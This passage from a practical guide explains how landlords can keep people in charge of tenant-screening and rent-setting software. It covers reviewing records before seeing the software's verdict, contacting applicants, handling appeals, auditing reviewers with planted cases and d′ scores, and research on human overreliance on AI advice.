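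3. The screen shows the recommendation and the reasons for it.
4. If a fact that could change the result is missing or in doubt, she contacts the applicant.
5. She decides and names the fact that settled it, whether she accepts the recommendation or overrides it.
6. A second person decides any appeal, and any case where the reviewer wanted to accept the applicant but changed her mind after seeing the recommendation.

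The same steps work for setting rent. The manager looks at her vacancies and writes down the rent she would charge before she sees the software's number, so that she doesn't base her own on it.

### What to show for each decision

| Decision | What the reviewer should see first | What the software may lack | What should never happen automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Court records with names, birth dates and outcomes, next to the application; the share of the rent the applicant would pay herself | References, or an illness that explains a debt | A denial, a larger deposit or a message that she doesn't qualify |
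| Rent change | The current rent, vacancies, the occupancy target and any rule that altered the calculated price | Road works, unfinished repairs, or a tenant the owner wants to keep | A rent increase in a renewal offer |
| Non-renewal | Each event behind the recommendation, with its date and how it ended | Repair disputes or a disability that explain those events | The notice that the lease will end |
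| Eviction filing | Every ledger entry, checked against bank records, and who owes each amount | Pending aid, withheld rent, or promises by staff or a chatbot | The formal notice, the court filing and the lockout |

The reviewer also needs to know how often the software is wrong. For applications, that is the share of earlier flags that turned out to be mistakes. For rents, she can compare the number of leases the software predicted with the number tenants signed. She should not see rivals' nonpublic data, because it can make it safer for landlords to coordinate rents.

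The actions in the last column are hard to undo. Software can send a payment reminder or lower the rent of an empty apartment by itself, because both are easy to correct. It could also add a late fee if a person checks the fee before it counts toward an eviction.

### Facts before the verdict

Showing people facts instead of a recommendation can stop a biased system from influencing them. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each responded to eight invented calls to a crisis hotline by sending either medical help or the police. Some had advice from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased against Black and Muslim men.

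When the biased AI recommended calling the police, clinicians followed it, and their odds of calling were 54% higher for a Black man than for a white man. When it only flagged a risk of violence, the difference was small and could be due to chance. Non-experts showed the same pattern. A screening report could likewise list "eviction case, 2021, dismissed" instead of recommending "decline". But people may also ignore correct flags, and the non-experts didn't significantly follow an unbiased AI's flags either.

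Adding an explanation to an AI's verdict is risky because it may make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested an AI assistant that helped people judge whether sentences were factually correct. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than people without any help. Those who saw only the verdict, or no verdict at all, didn't do significantly worse.

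Explanations seem to help when they make checking the AI's recommendation easier than doing the whole task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes this in five studies with 731 participants. A link to the line of a court record that gives the defendant's date of birth makes checking easier, but a paragraph about why an applicant is "high risk" probably doesn't.

The closest evidence for eviction filings comes from debt collection. If a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant a default judgment without a trial. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments the court had granted. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment,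 and in another 10% the amount should have been lower.

The researchers then had 66 law students review cases from the same court, allowing up to ten minutes per case. One group saw an AI's recommendations along with quotations highlighted in the original documents. These students assessed 5.3 percentage points more of the legal requirements correctly than the others and took 26% less time. When a creditor had requested more than its original complaint allowed, they noticed 94% of the time, compared with 61% for the others, although there were only 18 such cases. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but accepted some.

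The students with AI saw its recommendation from the start, so hiding it may matter less when the evidence is easy to check. All the students also used a checklist, which the court's staff didn't have. Even the students without AI rejected more defective cases than the court had. A checklist costs a landlord almost nothing. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a similar assistant could help courts check leases and rent ledgers in eviction cases, and a landlord could use one before filing.

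### A judgment before the recommendation

People judge better before they see wrong advice than afterwards, but they may abandon their judgment once they see the advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had 150 people read witness statements and decide how likely it was that a defendant was guilty. The AI's advice contradicted the statements in one of three cases. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the advice were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

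The people who had judged first then saw the advice and could confirm or change their judgment. Only 43.2% of them were right afterwards, compared with 34.2% in the other group, and the difference could be due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases found almost no difference between the groups, with 31.3% and 29.5% getting all three misleading cases right.

A provisional judgment therefore doesn't protect the final decision by itself, but it does record what the reviewer thought before the software could influence her. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI, which is why step 6 sends changed decisions to a second person.

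Other attempts to slow people down have had mixed results. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, three such measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the measures also made people rely less on correct advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that three measures of this kind failed in a 373-person experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective measures tend to be the most frustrating. A frustrated leasing agent may learn to click "reject" without reading.

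The factual questions in step 2 may be more useful than the provisional decision. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that seeing an AI model's two most likely answers gave people no meaningful gain on 76 questions the model had answered wrongly. People who answered smaller parts of a question, without seeing the model's answers, didn't show the same sign of relying too much on the model. "Do these birth dates match?" is a smaller question than "Would this person be a good tenant?", and it has a definite answer.

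### Reasons and doubts

Reviewers should give a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one, so that agreeing isn't the easier choice, as it was in RealPage's software. The reason has to be specific, such as "court record shows a judgment in March 2025, birth date matches", because a reviewer could paste a general one like "meets policy" into every file.

Reviewers also need a way to say they don't know. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people sought advice less and answered more accurately, but they still withheld judgment much less often than people without AI. A "can't tell yet" button may therefore go unused. A landlord could make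 that answer the default whenever the case outcome or a birth date is missing, and judge reviewers on accuracy instead of speed.

### Contacting the tenant, and the appeal

Asking the applicant may be the quickest way to resolve a doubtful record. According to the National Consumer Law Center, HUD's 2024 screening guidance advised landlords to make their own decision even when a report recommends denial, and to let applicants dispute a record's accuracy or relevance. The advice is still good, though HUD has probably revoked the guidance.

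Relevance matters because even an accurate record can mislead. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights notes that tenants whose landlords ignore code violations are regularly advised to withhold rent until the landlord makes repairs or takes them to court, where a judge can order the repairs. An eviction can also be related to domestic violence. A reviewer would learn about such circumstances by asking the applicant what the case was about.

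Deciding how long to wait for an applicant's answer is harder. HUD proposed in 2024 that subsidized landlords give applicants a copy of their criminal record and 15 days to respond before denying them, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. If an empty apartment costs $65 a day, a 15-day wait costs $975 and a two-day wait costs $130. A private landlord could send the record by text message or email, hold the apartment for two days and process other applications in the meantime. Before a non-renewal or an eviction filing, the landlord can usually wait longer because the tenant still lives in the apartment.

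A second opinion on every case may not improve decisions. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had people judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, participants who always saw a second opinion followed the AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected more of its correct advice. Their overall accuracy didn't improve. In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked followed the AI's wrong advice less often without rejecting more of its correct advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI.

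This supports limiting second review to appeals and cases of real doubt. The person who hears an appeal shouldn't work for the first reviewer, and should read the tenant's evidence before the first reviewer's reasons.

### Will discretion lead to unequal treatment?

Staff who can make exceptions can also favor applicants they like. In *Don't Let AI Make Your Leasing Decisions* (2026), Entrata, which sells screening software, warns that inconsistency is the fastest way to invite a discrimination claim. It recommends applying the same written criteria to everyone, but also individually assessing each applicant who might be turned down. These recommendations conflict if the criteria list only reasons for rejection.

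The criteria should also state which circumstances can excuse a record and what proof is enough. For example, a landlord might disregard an eviction case over withheld rent if the applicant can show she had asked for repairs. The criteria could also say how a conviction's severity, its age and a good rental history since affect the decision. Everyone facing a denial should get the same message inviting such evidence, so that a second look doesn't depend on whether the agent feels sympathetic.

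The landlord can compare how often reviewers override the AI's recommendations for different groups of applicants. Suppose reviewers override 10 of 40 recommended denials for applicants without housing vouchers, but only 4 of 40 for applicants with them. The gap may come from discrimination or from differences in the applicants' files, so someone should read all 80 files to find out why it exists.

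### What the override rate misses

Suppose software makes 120 adverse recommendations a month, and 24 of them are wrong. Reviewing all 120 for 15 minutes each takes 30 hours, which costs $900 at $30 an hour. A reviewer who catches 30% of the mistakes leaves about 17 wrongful denials, while one who catches 80% leaves about 5.

The landlord can't tell these reviewers apart by how often they override the software, because a reviewer can also override recommendations that were right.

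| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 24 | 7 | 19 |
| Correct recommendations overridden, out of 96 | 13 | 1 |
| All overrides, out of 120 | 20 (17%) | 20 (17%) |
| Wrongful denials that remain | 17 | 5 |

Each reviewer has confirmed 100 denials. An auditor could check 20 of each reviewer's denials at random every month, using the court records to reach her own conclusion before she sees the reviewer's. On average, she would find between three and four wrongful denials by Reviewer A and one by Reviewer B. One month's results would be weak evidence, since either reviewer could easily have two by chance. Over six months, she would expect about 20 for A and 6 for B, which is a clear difference. She should also check some of the overrides, because 13 of A's were mistakes.

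### Planted test cases

Planted cases let a landlord test reviewers without relying on an auditor to find the truth, because the landlord already knows it. Someone invents applicants, puts an error in some of their files, such as a stranger's conviction, and mixes the files with real ones. The landlord must remove the invented applicants before anyone sends them a letter or holds an apartment for them.

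Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend mixing cases with errors and cases without, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise look perfect. They combine the two results in a standard measure of how well someone tells good cases from bad:

d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations overridden) − z(share of correct recommendations overridden)

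Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who overrides at random scores 0. Reviewers A and B have identical override rates, but A scores about 0.6 and B about 3.1. With 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases, the standard error is about 0.25 for a moderately good reviewer, which is small enough to distinguish A from B but not two reviewers whose scores differ by 0.2. At 15 minutes each, 200 cases take 50 hours, or about four hours a month over a year.

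The test should measure how often reviewers correct wrong recommendations as well as how often they question them, because a leasing reviewer can write "birth date looks odd" and still confirm the denial. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right.

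Reviewers may also lose skills they no longer use. Gan and Gan cite a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes might explain the drop, but it is a good reason to have reviewers judge some files entirely without the software's recommendation.

### Where to save time

Whether reviewing a recommendation is worth the time depends on how often the software is wrong, how many mistakes the reviewer catches and what a mistake costs. Review pays if

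review time < share of recommendations that are wrong × share of mistakes caught × time lost to each mistake.

If review takes 15 minutes per file and 20% of recommendations are wrong, review by Reviewer B is worthwhile when a wrongful denial wastes more than 94 minutes. For Reviewer A, the threshold is 250 minutes. An applicant who has to restart her search will probably lose more time than that, but most of that loss doesn't fall on the landlord.

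A reviewer who is short of time should start with the check most likely to expose an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model check drafts that each contained one planted wrong figure. The model caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may search differently, but a leasing reviewer with only a minute should probably compare birth dates first.

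The landlord can also cut the number of wrong recommendations. If an audit shows that 10 of the 24 mistakes come from confusing an applicant with someone who has the same name, requiring a matching birth date might remove most of those 10 before anyone has to review them.

Favorable recommendations need less attention, but someone should still check a small random sample. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food-assistance payments in different US jurisdictions. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the errors the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met their error target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 24 met it by also carrying out ordinary reviews, which can find errors the AI missed. Reducing reviewers' correction rate from 80% to 60% did about as much harm as reducing the AI's detection rate by the same amount, so training reviewers may help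 as much as buying better software.

### Large and small landlords

A landlord with thousands of apartments can afford the whole procedure. It can assign the reviews to trained staff who earn no commission, have a separate team hear appeals, and compare results across buildings. It also has enough cases for its audits to give meaningful results.

An owner with four apartments might fill one vacancy a year and have no colleague to hear an appeal. She would have only a handful of files to audit. She should write down her criteria before she reads the first application and buy a report without a score or recommendation. If six of 30 applicants have a worrying record, reviewing those six for 15 minutes each takes an hour and a half.

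She also needs to follow up on the report's findings. MassLandlords' *HUD Issues Guidance on Screening Tenants under the Fair Housing Act* advises landlords to do this whether they run their own checks or use a screening service. If an applicant appeals, she could ask another local landlord or a housing mediator to review the file, with the applicant's consent. If nobody is available, she can at least reread the file the next day, starting with the applicant's explanation.
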